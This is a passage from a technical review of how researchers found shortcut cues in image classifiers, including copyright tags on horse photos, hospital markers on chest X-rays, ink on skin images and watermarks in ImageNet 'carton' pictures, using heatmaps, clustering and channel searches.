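3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Estimate how many groups the links form. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table whose diagonal gives each heatmap's number of links. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue equal to zero for every group that has no links to the rest. Real groups usually have some stray links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, the eigengap. (The study used a normalised version of L.)
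5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and examine the most distinctive ones. A two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, can help with this step.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies for recognising a horse picture. The classifier looked for a horse and rider, a tag in a portrait-format picture, hurdles and other riding equipment, or a tag in a landscape-format picture. The tag produced two groups, probably because squeezing both formats into the same square left it with a different position and shape in each. By the same reasoning, SpRAy might split a tag that appeared in many places into groups too small to notice.

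SpRAy found the tag in the horse pictures, but the researchers already knew about it from 2016. The method could still have directed an auditor who didn't know about the tag to the right category. When the researchers ranked all 20 categories by their second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when the heatmaps nearly fall into separate groups, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier but only sixth for the neural network.

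SpRAy also needed very little spatial detail. The researchers report qualitatively similar results with grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50, and a 5×5 grid has just 25 numbers per picture.

Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones. The largest gap in the eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single connected group, and pictures with similar scenes and colours ended up close together. This comparison somewhat favours heatmaps, because the researchers had shrunk both the photographs and the heatmaps to 20×20 pixels, and a line of small print practically vanishes from a photograph at that size. A heatmap can still show the tag, because a tag that decides the classification has high relevance however few pixels it covers.

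According to the study, SpRAy summarizes strategies without human interaction, but a person still has to interpret the groups. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide for the analysis software ViRelAy, illustrates this with the same classifier. The analysts learned little from automatic grouping by k-means, a standard clustering method, so they looked for small isolated clusters in the t-SNE plot. They found several for "horse" but none for "bird". The reason for a cluster wasn't obvious from a single picture, but when they viewed several side by side, they saw copyright notices along the bottom. Heatmaps laid over the pictures then showed that the relevance was concentrated on the notices. The "tag" was actually several similar notices, a different one for each cluster.

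In this walk-through, the plot showed an anomaly, a person identified the cue by comparing whole pictures, and the heatmaps showed where it was. But the plot was made from heatmaps, so even the first step used spatial information.

### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy did find a previously unknown shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the empty space by repeating its edge pixels, and cut out the central 227×227 pixels. For a 4:3 landscape photograph, this leaves bands at the top and bottom that together cover about 15% of the input. In aeroplane pictures, the bands are mostly plain blue because the edge of the photograph is usually sky.

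The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy's eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom borders. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps was less useful, as it separated planes against blue sky from planes on the ground.

The ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it would have been misleading here. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was 0.09, the lowest of any category, which suggests that it concentrates on the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the borders consistently but doesn't depend on them most of the time.

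They tested the dependence by making the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it instead of padding it, and filling the bands with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, all five lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping did and much less than random colours did.

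The results for the roughly 4,700 test pictures without aeroplanes were consistent with this. Sky-blue bands raised their aeroplane scores, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered them. Plain bands had a larger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, which matches the heatmaps. The evidence for this shortcut is more systematic than that for the horse tag, although it shows changes in scores rather than in classifications.

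### Comparing the classifiers' decisions

Some methods measure how similar a classifier's decisions are to another classifier's, without identifying which parts of the picture led to those decisions. The supplement to the 2019 study adapts one such method, which other researchers developed to compare neural networks with humans and monkeys.

The first test compared the average precision of the two classifiers in each category. The neural network did far better on "bird", "dog" and "sheep". "Horse", "boat" and "aeroplane", the categories in which SpRAy had found suspicious strategies, did not stand out.

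For the second test, the researchers divided the horse pictures by brightness, horse size and the proportions of the box around the horse, a rough measure of pose. They then also divided them by two features SpRAy had identified, the tag and the hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network's share was nearly the same in both. Comparing outputs can therefore support a suspicion about the tag, but only if someone has already thought to divide the pictures by it.

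This kind of comparison can mislead. Both classifiers seemed to do better when a hurdle was present, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle. The network was responding to the horse and the rider's knees. Jumping horses are often photographed from the front, which gives a tall, narrow view, so pictures with a hurdle often show a pose that the network recognises easily.

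### Would a summary without positions have been enough?

The later tests of the horse tag described above all use heatmaps. So does *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which found that a classifier on another dataset relied on a logo in the lower-left corner. There seems to be no published test of whether pooled features would expose the horse tag, so the answer has to come from reasoning about how the classifier works.

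The Fisher vector classifier's average precision was 80.45% for horses, but only 45.90% for birds, 59.92% for cats, 47.60% for cows, 42.28% for dogs and 49.58% for sheep. An auditor could have wondered why it did so much better on horses, but would have had no reason to suspect a copyright tag in particular, since riders and hurdles could also make horse pictures easy to recognise.

The heatmaps would be useless without positions. A 5×5 grid was enough for SpRAy, but a 1×1 grid would contain only the sum of a picture's relevance, which is the class score. A pooled analysis would have to divide the score by feature instead of by position.

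The first stage of LRP for Fisher vectors already does this, because it calculates how much each of the 330,000 numbers contributes to the score. An analyst could add up the matching contributions from the eight areas, which would leave 41,216 per picture and remove the information about position. In the tagged picture described above, nearly all the relevance fell on the tag, so the largest contributions must have come mainly from numbers that the tag's descriptors dominated. Pictures with the same copyright notice contain the same letters, so they have similar descriptors. If an analyst clustered the pictures by their contributions, the tagged ones might well form groups, and someone who compared the pictures in a group could spot the copyright notice.

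The plain averages are less promising than the contributions because they don't include the classifier's weights, which make the tag count for more than its size would suggest. The descriptors record only edges in grey patches, so twigs, fence wire or a bridle might resemble small print. Over a whole picture, ordinary variation in such details could easily exceed the tag's effect on the averages.

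Neither approach would locate the tag. Keeping the eight areas separate would narrow the location to a quarter of the picture, but that would be a coarse spatially resolved analysis rather than a pooled one.

The aeroplane padding would probably be harder to recognise from pooled features. Features that respond to plain blue bands probably also respond to real sky. An auditor who found that "aeroplane" depended on smooth blue areas would probably conclude that the network was using the sky, as the Fisher vector classifier did. She would need a heatmap to see that some of the relevance lay outside the original photograph.

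A simple experiment would be to label which horse pictures have the copyright tag, run SpRAy's clustering on the 41,216 contributions instead of the heatmaps, and check whether the tagged pictures separate from the rest.

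## Were hospital markers on medical images really a local cue?

A chest X-ray often shows a small metal letter near one corner, which a technician placed there to mark the patient's left or right side. These laterality tokens differ between hospitals, so a network can use them to identify the hospital. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, recognising the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis. The token resembles the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but the study that drew attention to it also found traces of the hospital across most of the image.

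### Pneumonia networks at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia keep their accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for radiology networks. They used 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network.

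The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. According to the researchers, the Mount Sinai rate was higher because most images there showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and because the labelling software there counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

The classifier was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that ends in a 7×7 feature grid. When trained on NIH images, it had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai and 0.725 on images from Indiana. When trained on Mount Sinai images, it had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images, 0.717 on NIH images and 0.756 on Indiana images. The drops between the NIH and Mount Sinai were statistically significant, but the drops in Indiana were not, perhaps because the Indiana collection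 contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

A network trained on both large collections did much better on new pictures from the two hospitals combined, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC fell to 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. On each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the single-hospital networks achieved. The gain came from comparing pictures across hospitals. In a random pair of one picture with pneumonia and one without, drawn from the combined collections, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. Ranking pictures by hospital alone gets all of those pairs right, and when Zech and colleagues tried it, the AUC was 0.861.

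The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes mostly from losing an artificial advantage. In Indiana, the joint network scored higher than either single-hospital network.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated results, the researchers assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

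| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks performed on images from the two hospitals that supplied the training data. Their performance on images from Indiana did not improve. The measured scores there fell, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

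This experiment confirms that the networks exploited the hospital's identity, but it doesn't show which features they used to recognise it. A network that relied on metal tokens could produce the same table as one that relied on traces of image compression.

### Where in the picture the hospital showed

The researchers next trained a separate network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%).

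They then applied its final layer to each of the 49 cells of the feature grid, which gives the kind of local scores that Karjauv later computed for ordinary photographs. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 cells per image gave a probability of at least 95% that the image came from the NIH. The count ranged from 21 to 49, far more cells than a metal token covers.

The published heatmaps give a different impression because the way the researchers drew them makes the token in the corner stand out. For each cell, they subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals from the NIH score, then subtracted the mean over all 49 cells. They explain that without this step, the strongest regions did not stand out because so many regions favoured the right hospital.

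When the class score is the average of the local scores, the subtracted mean is the picture's overall evidence for the NIH, so subtracting it leaves only the variation between cells. Suppose that 47 cells each have a value of 5 and the two cells that contain a token each have a value of 12. The two token cells supply 24 of the total of 259, or about 9%. After the subtraction, they each have a value of 6.7 and every other cell has −0.3. The tokens now appear to be the only evidence for the hospital, although the other cells supplied about 91% of it.

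The two findings are compatible because the token can be the most influential spot in the image even if the network would recognise the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues conclude that their networks did not need the token to do so, and suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images could have been enough.

That conclusion is plausible, but the count of 35.7 cells doesn't prove it. Because receptive fields overlap, a token could influence cells far from it. About 70% of the pictures came from the NIH, which may have made the network more likely to predict the NIH wherever the local evidence was weak. Counting the cells in Mount Sinai pictures that the network wrongly assigned to the NIH would help rule this out. The most direct test would be to cover the tokens and see whether the network could still identify the hospital, but the study reports no such test.

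Better evidence for widespread traces comes from within Mount Sinai. A network trained to tell portable X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers found out why only by looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white instead of black. The emergency images also carried distinctive text, which is a local cue, but the inversion affects every pixel.

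Such a trace is a diffuse site signature, a property of the whole image that reveals where it came from. The department signature was also somewhat predictive of pneumonia, which appeared in 41.1% of inpatients' images and 32.8% of emergency patients' images. A network trained at a single hospital could therefore still use this kind of shortcut.

### What the pooled features revealed

Hospital recognition is an easier test for pooled analysis than the copyright tag was, because the signature is present at most positions. Pooled analysis did detect the difference between hospitals. Zech and colleagues analyzed each picture's bottleneck features, a short list of numbers near the end of the network with no information about position. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which measurements vary most. The hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia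 did, and the Mount Sinai pictures were largely separate from the others.

An auditor who saw this plot would have good reason to worry about the mixture of hospitals. But she would need to know which hospital each image came from to interpret the groups, and she could not tell from the plot whether the difference came from tokens, scanners or patients. Mount Sinai's patients were older than the NIH's, averaging 63 years compared with 47, and many were probably sicker. Some of the separation could therefore reflect real differences in anatomy and disease.

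The researchers also report no comparable separation in the plot between images from the NIH and Indiana, although the network they trained to identify hospitals told them apart with few errors. A plot of the directions of greatest variation can leave out other directions that a classifier can use.

People raised the first suspicion in this case, doubting that good results at one hospital would hold at others. Tests at outside hospitals supported the doubt, and the pooled features showed how strongly the images differed by hospital. Heatmaps then highlighted the token, but people noticed the inverted colours only when they compared the images.

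### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

Two years later, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the data before they examined any network. Several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly, a problem the researchers call worst-case confounding. In their department's account of the work (Allen School, 2021), Janizek explains that a network trained on such data can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease.

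They reproduced the problem with 408 COVID-19 images from a GitHub collection, originally taken from scientific publications and websites, and the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues used. The network, again a DenseNet-121, did well on new images from these sources but lost half its performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish pictures. These came from two repositories that one research team had published, both covering the same region, so the positive and negative pictures should have been more alike. The networks still did well on new Spanish pictures and poorly on the first collection. One repository covered a single hospital and the other several, and they dated from different periods.

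The drop persisted when DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that the positive pictures from publications might have shown unusually clear disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Another was that a large network might be more prone to learning shortcuts, so they also tried simpler models.

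One of those simpler models was a single linear classifier fitted to the 1,024 features from the second-to-last layer of a DenseNet-121 trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not X-rays. These features are pooled across the image and don't record positions, yet the gap between inside and outside results was no smaller. They apparently contained enough information about the source to support the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show how much of that information came from markers.

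### From heatmaps to edited radiographs

To find out what the networks used, the researchers computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients. This method gradually changes a reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly each pixel's change affects the output along the way. It then averages the results over many reference images, in this case COVID-negative ones from the training data.

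The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. They often highlighted laterality markers too, and arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the GitHub pictures. They also highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers attribute the highlighting in these areas to differences in how patients stood and whether the X-rays passed through them from front to back or back to front. In one COVID-positive picture, the bottom corners were brightest, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Janizek told the Allen School that a network might appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many.

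The same differences were visible without a network. When the researchers averaged all the images in each repository pixel by pixel, the markers and border brightness differed clearly between repositories. The markers remained visible after averaging because they usually occupy the same corner.

The researchers also generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to change to resemble one with the opposite diagnosis. They used CycleGAN, a method that trains two image-generating networks together. One turns negative images into positive-looking ones, and the other does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators toward realistic results. The generators are also trained so that an image converted in one direction and then back should match the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

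The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new category, so the generators had changed most of the features the classifiers relied on. But the conversions altered the lungs, markers and borders together, so it is impossible to tell how much the markers contributed.

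A more specific test swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. In the published example, the swap raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. Whether either image changed category also depends on the starting values.

As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive picture's score as much as the marker did. For the negative picture, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that four random patches raised the score more than the marker did. The marker clearly influenced the output, but some other small areas could shift it as far.

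The researchers tested the patient's position in a similar way. The shoulders tended to appear higher in positive images, so they moved the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners. This raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than 996 of the 1,000 random patches did. Shoulders appear in a specific place, but they are part of the patient, so a technician couldn't remove them the way they could remove a metal letter.

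These tests confirm that the network used the marker in those images. They don't show that it would have diagnosed COVID-19 properly without markers, and the heatmaps and shoulder test suggest that other shortcuts would have remained.

Restricting a classifier to the lungs removes most markers. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that did this by using one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the image. Its heatmaps agreed with the areas radiologists considered important, but the researchers still found a bias towards particular databases. A signature that covers the whole image also covers the lungs, so a heatmap can highlight the right area even when the network relies on the wrong property of it.

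*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* identified two possible signatures of this kind, sharpness and contrast. The study used networks that each detect one type of shortcut and checked whether their scores separated COVID-positive from COVID-negative images. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 would indicate that the shortcut was available in the data. The sharpness and contrast detectors found differences in COVIDx, a widely accessible collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This approach can identify a diffuse signature only if someone has already built a detector for it, and it doesn't show that any particular diagnostic network uses the signature.

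Tests at outside hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it without losing accuracy. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

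### Annotations in a pretrained network

A classifier can also inherit a preference for text from the pretrained network that supplies its image representations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*) investigated this with PubMedCLIP, which Karjauv used to group X-ray patches but which here turned each image into a single vector. The researchers combined 2,597 NIH images with 535 from the GitHub collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used, and trained a linear classifier on the vectors to detect COVID-19.

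The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, with the positive and negative classes weighted equally. It was right about every NIH picture in the test set, all of which were negative. On the GitHub pictures its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative ones (40%). That is a small sample, but the result fits the suspicion that the classifier had partly learned to recognise which source a picture came from.

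This breakdown requires knowing the source of each picture. To look for the problem without that information, the researchers used their method, BiLRP, to explain why two pictures had similar vectors in PubMedCLIP. The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each entry back to both pictures, producing a heatmap for each. It then combines the two heatmaps for each entry and sums the results, which gives a score to every pair of places, one in each picture.

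For pairs of COVID-positive pictures, the highest scores linked text-like annotations in one picture to those in the other. Heatmaps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations. In negative pictures, the evidence against COVID-19 was often in the upper right corner, where the NIH pictures tended to have their marks. The researchers suggest that the classifier often mistook negative GitHub pictures for positive ones because those pictures lacked the marks.

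When the researchers plotted the vectors with t-SNE, the clusters also corresponded more closely to source than to diagnosis. As with the principal components, someone had to colour the points by source to see this, and the plot did not show that text was involved. The researchers likewise note that their plot can show the importance of a known artifact, whereas their explanations can help a person identify an unknown one.

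The study deliberately recreated a mixture of sources that earlier work had shown to be risky. Heatmaps then linked the problem to text. The researchers switched off text-sensitive channels in a related network, but only for photographs of trucks. They did not try this on the X-rays, or remove the annotations and measure the result, so it is unclear how many of the ten false alarms came from annotations and how many from less visible differences between the sources.

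### Ink and patches on skin images

Photographs of skin lesions offer a cleaner test, because researchers can photograph the same lesion with and without a mark. Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affected a commercially available melanoma classifier. They suspected the ink because they knew how clinics prepare patients.

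The study used 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without ink, the classifier correctly labeled 84.1% of the benign moles as benign. With ink, it labeled only 45.8% correctly, so the ink caused a net increase of 41 false alarms. Heatmaps highlighted the ink. When the researchers cropped the pictures to exclude it, the share of benign moles labeled correctly rose to 97.2%.

Removing the ink therefore removed the false alarms it had caused. But the cropped pictures gave better results than the original pictures without ink, so cropping must have helped in other ways, perhaps by excluding hair or other distractions in the surrounding skin. Even in this case, comparing only the inked and cropped pictures would have exaggerated the effect of the ink.

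Coloured patches on the skin are a shortcut in the opposite direction. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a public collection in which nearly half of the benign pictures contained such patches and none of the malignant ones did. Anyone comparing the two groups can see this pattern, so no heatmap was needed to suspect a shortcut. They retrained a network with a penalty for using the patches, and its results improved slightly, including on pictures without patches.

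That improvement doesn't measure how dangerous the shortcut was. The worst outcome would be for the network to call a melanoma benign because there is a patch beside it, but the collection contained no pictures of melanomas with patches. Adding patches to pictures of melanomas and computing Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would measure that risk.

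## Did channel-level analysis find the watermarks in ImageNet?

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) category have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2022) reports that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. Researchers have since looked for channels that detect such watermarks in more than twenty networks, which makes this the best-documented case for judging whether pooled analysis can find a localized cue.

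### Heatmaps came first

The earliest published link between the watermark and "carton" seems to come from heatmaps. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) applied SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to ImageNet. Their study first circulated as a preprint in 2019, and the December 2020 version shows the carton watermark. Li and colleagues submitted their paper two years later and describe the watermark as their own discovery. They also illustrate it with a kind of heatmap, which for a ResNet-50 is concentrated on the characters.

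SpRAy needed changes to work on ImageNet. A person could compare eigenvalues by hand for the 20 categories in the dataset with the horse pictures, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Anders and colleagues therefore computed a separability score for each category. They clustered the category's heatmaps in several ways and, for each clustering, looked for directions in which the clusters' centres are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. The score is high when such directions exist, so the network seems to recognise a high-scoring category in several distinct ways.

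They calculated the scores for VGG16 and then looked for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring categories, the 20 lowest-scoring categories, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score ranked categories with a suspicious cue well above those without one. In the other two groups, it did little better than chance, and a few low-scoring categories also contained suspicious cues.

The researchers still had to inspect the high-scoring categories. A two-dimensional plot of the clustering showed groups of heatmaps far from the rest, and they viewed images from those groups beside the heatmaps. In "carton" they saw the Chinese characters in the centre and, at the bottom right, a watermark in Latin letters that also appears in other categories. One group in "garbage truck" shared a watermark, and one in "mountain bike" had both a watermark and a grey border.

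A group can stand out without revealing a shortcut. In the "swimming trunks" class, the group that stood out most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious group, which showed men's bare upper bodies, ranked third out of 32.

SpRAy also missed a cue in a controlled test. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of one digit for each network. The network trained with coloured 8s tended to misclassify other coloured digits as 8s, yet its separability score was close to zero.

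### How strongly the watermark affects predictions

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that classifiers use the watermark. They created ImageNet-W, a copy of ImageNet's validation set with a transparent line of Chinese characters across the centre of each picture. None of the original validation pictures of cartons has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all pictures, as one would expect if it had learned to rely on the characters.

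Adding the watermark raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points but lowered its accuracy over all categories from 76.1% to 49.4%. In one example, the prediction changed from "goldfish" to "carton". The added characters spell the Chinese word for "shortcut", not the name of a factory, so the network responds more to the presence of such text than to its content.

Across all the models Li and colleagues tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7. Versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons even though they weren't trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web pictures used to train some of these versions, which may explain the gain.

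However, the fall in overall accuracy does not measure how often the watermark makes a network answer "carton". For the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6, so many of the new errors must involve other categories. The watermark may hide part of the object, or the network may associate it with other categories too.

The figures also put an upper limit on the network's spurious score, which is the share of pictures that switch to the suspect category when the cue is added. Since the ResNet-50 still classifies 49.4% of the watermarked pictures correctly, and almost none of those show cartons, at most about 51% can have switched to "carton". The true share is probably much lower. Adebayo and colleagues call a model dependent on a cue only if its score is above 85%, so this network would not qualify, even though the watermark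 corrects most of its errors on cartons.

### Searching the channels without a suspected cue

Heatmaps revealed the carton watermark, but analysing the network's channels might have revealed it too. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) introduced a search that requires neither a suspected cue nor any images. They reasoned that a watermark has little in common with the animals, vehicles and tools that ImageNet networks learn to recognise, so a channel that detects watermarks should behave unlike most others in its layer.

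For ResNet-18, the search works as follows:

1. For each of the 512 channels in the pooled layer, start with an image of random noise and adjust it in 500 small steps to make the channel's mean as high as possible. Do this five times from different noise.
2. Show the five images to the network and average each channel's response over them. This gives a list of 512 numbers for every channel, which describes how the whole layer responds to that channel's favourite images.
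3. Measure the distance between every two channels by the angle θ between their lists, as √((1 − cos θ)/2).
4. Flag the 1% of channels that are most isolated. The local outlier factor, a standard method, compares how thinly populated a channel's surroundings are with those of its 20 nearest neighbours.

The distance is 0 when two lists have the same proportions. Since the pooled values can't be negative, the angle between two lists never exceeds 90 degrees, and the largest possible distance is about 0.71. Two channels are that far apart only if no channel in the layer responds to both channels' images.

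Every number in this procedure is a pooled value, but the procedure probably avoids much of the dilution that makes small cues hard to find, because it generates its own images. A watermark in a photograph may affect only two of 49 positions. An image designed to maximise a channel's mean can repeat the same strokes across the whole frame, since each additional response raises the mean. The search can therefore find a channel that detects small marks without having to find a small mark in a photograph.

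Bykov and colleagues first tested the distance on a network trained to recognise 200 kinds of object and the ten handwritten digits. They treated the network's 210 outputs as channels and checked whether outlier detection would single out the digits. The five outlier methods they tried with this distance had AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87, with an average of 0.76. The method used in the later searches scored 0.87. An ordinary correlation between the outputs' responses to real pictures averaged 0.80, so the new distance's main advantage is that it needs no data. White digits that fill a black frame are also much easier to tell from ordinary photographs than watermarked photographs are.

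### Hits and misses

The searches of four trained networks gave mixed results. The last column gives the number of flagged channels that Bykov and colleagues identify as detecting written characters.

| Network | Channels searched | Share flagged | Channels flagged | Character detectors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
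| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | 0 |

(The paper gives the number for ResNet-18 as five but lists six channels.)

The clearest example was neuron 154 in ResNet-18, whose synthetic images contained shapes that resembled Chinese characters. To check this, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary pictures and measured how well each channel separated the copies from the originals. Neuron 154 had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer, and the channels closest to it had the next highest.

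If the channel's mean is normally distributed, an AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations. That is a strong response, but it would not isolate a rare watermark. If one picture in a hundred had a watermark, selecting every picture that scored above the median watermarked picture would catch half of the watermarked pictures, but they would make up only about a quarter of the selection. Their share would be larger at the very top of the ranking.

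The misses depended partly on the threshold. DenseNet-121 has a channel that responds to Latin text, neuron 427, but it was not among the most isolated 1% of channels. It appeared only when Bykov and colleagues raised the threshold to 3.5%, which increased the number of channels to inspect from 10 to 35. An auditor who didn't know about the channel would have had no particular reason to choose 3.5% over 1% or 10%.

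In the CLIP network, the most isolated channel responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. The network may still have a watermark detector. The threshold was four times stricter than in the first three searches, and Li and colleagues found that CLIP networks with a different architecture do respond to watermarks. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when many channels have learned the same unwanted feature, because those channels no longer look unusual. CLIP learns from captions, so it might well have many channels that respond to text.

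Even so, the search considerably reduces the manual work. In MobileNetV2, a person had to look at the synthetic images of only 13 of the 1,280 channels, and four of those 13 were character detectors.

### Detectors that survive retraining

People often adapt networks trained on ImageNet to other tasks. Bykov and colleagues retrained the DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, letting all its weights change. The Latin-text channel's AUC for detecting text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The Chinese-character channel behaved similarly, and the search flagged both channels again.

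X-rays often contain letters and annotations, which a network that begins with a text detector could easily learn to use. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted, but they showed only that the channels still detected text. To find out whether the retrained network's diagnoses depend on text, they would have had to add text to the X-rays or remove it and compare the diagnoses.

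### Testing for a suspected cue

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 popular ImageNet networks directly for the watermark, which researchers already knew about. They started with 1,000 sample pictures and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four altered copies of each of the remaining 998, adding seven random characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in numerals. They placed the characters at random so that a network could not use their position to detect them.

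For each channel and each output category, they calculated how well its value separated altered pictures from originals. The test was pooled because they averaged each channel over all positions. They also counted responses in either direction. If a category's score always falls when a watermark appears, its AUC is 0, and they treated this as perfect separation, just like an AUC of 1.

The categories most sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi letters and numerals included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a legitimate clue. The categories most sensitive to Chinese characters, which included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", had no such connection with text, and their AUCs were considerably higher. In other categories, the score consistently fell when Chinese characters appeared. Li and colleagues had linked the watermark only to "carton", so the links to other categories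 found by the pooled test were new.

In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 output categories were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. All the categories share the same channels, and some of these channels separated watermarked pictures from originals with a score above 0.95. A single such channel can shift the output for every category in which it has a noticeable weight, so the sensitivity of 285 categories does not require 285 separate shortcuts in the training data.

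However, the added text was not very small, with a font size of 30 in a picture 224 pixels wide. If that means 30 pixels, seven Chinese characters form a strip of about 210 by 30 pixels, roughly an eighth of the picture or one row of the 7×7 grid. Averaging dilutes such a strip far less than a tag that covers two cells. Latin letters are also narrower and have fewer strokes than Chinese characters at the same font size, so the amount of ink may explain some of the difference between the scripts. Repeating the test with smaller characters would show at what size the channel means stop responding.

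### A text detector in a B-cos network

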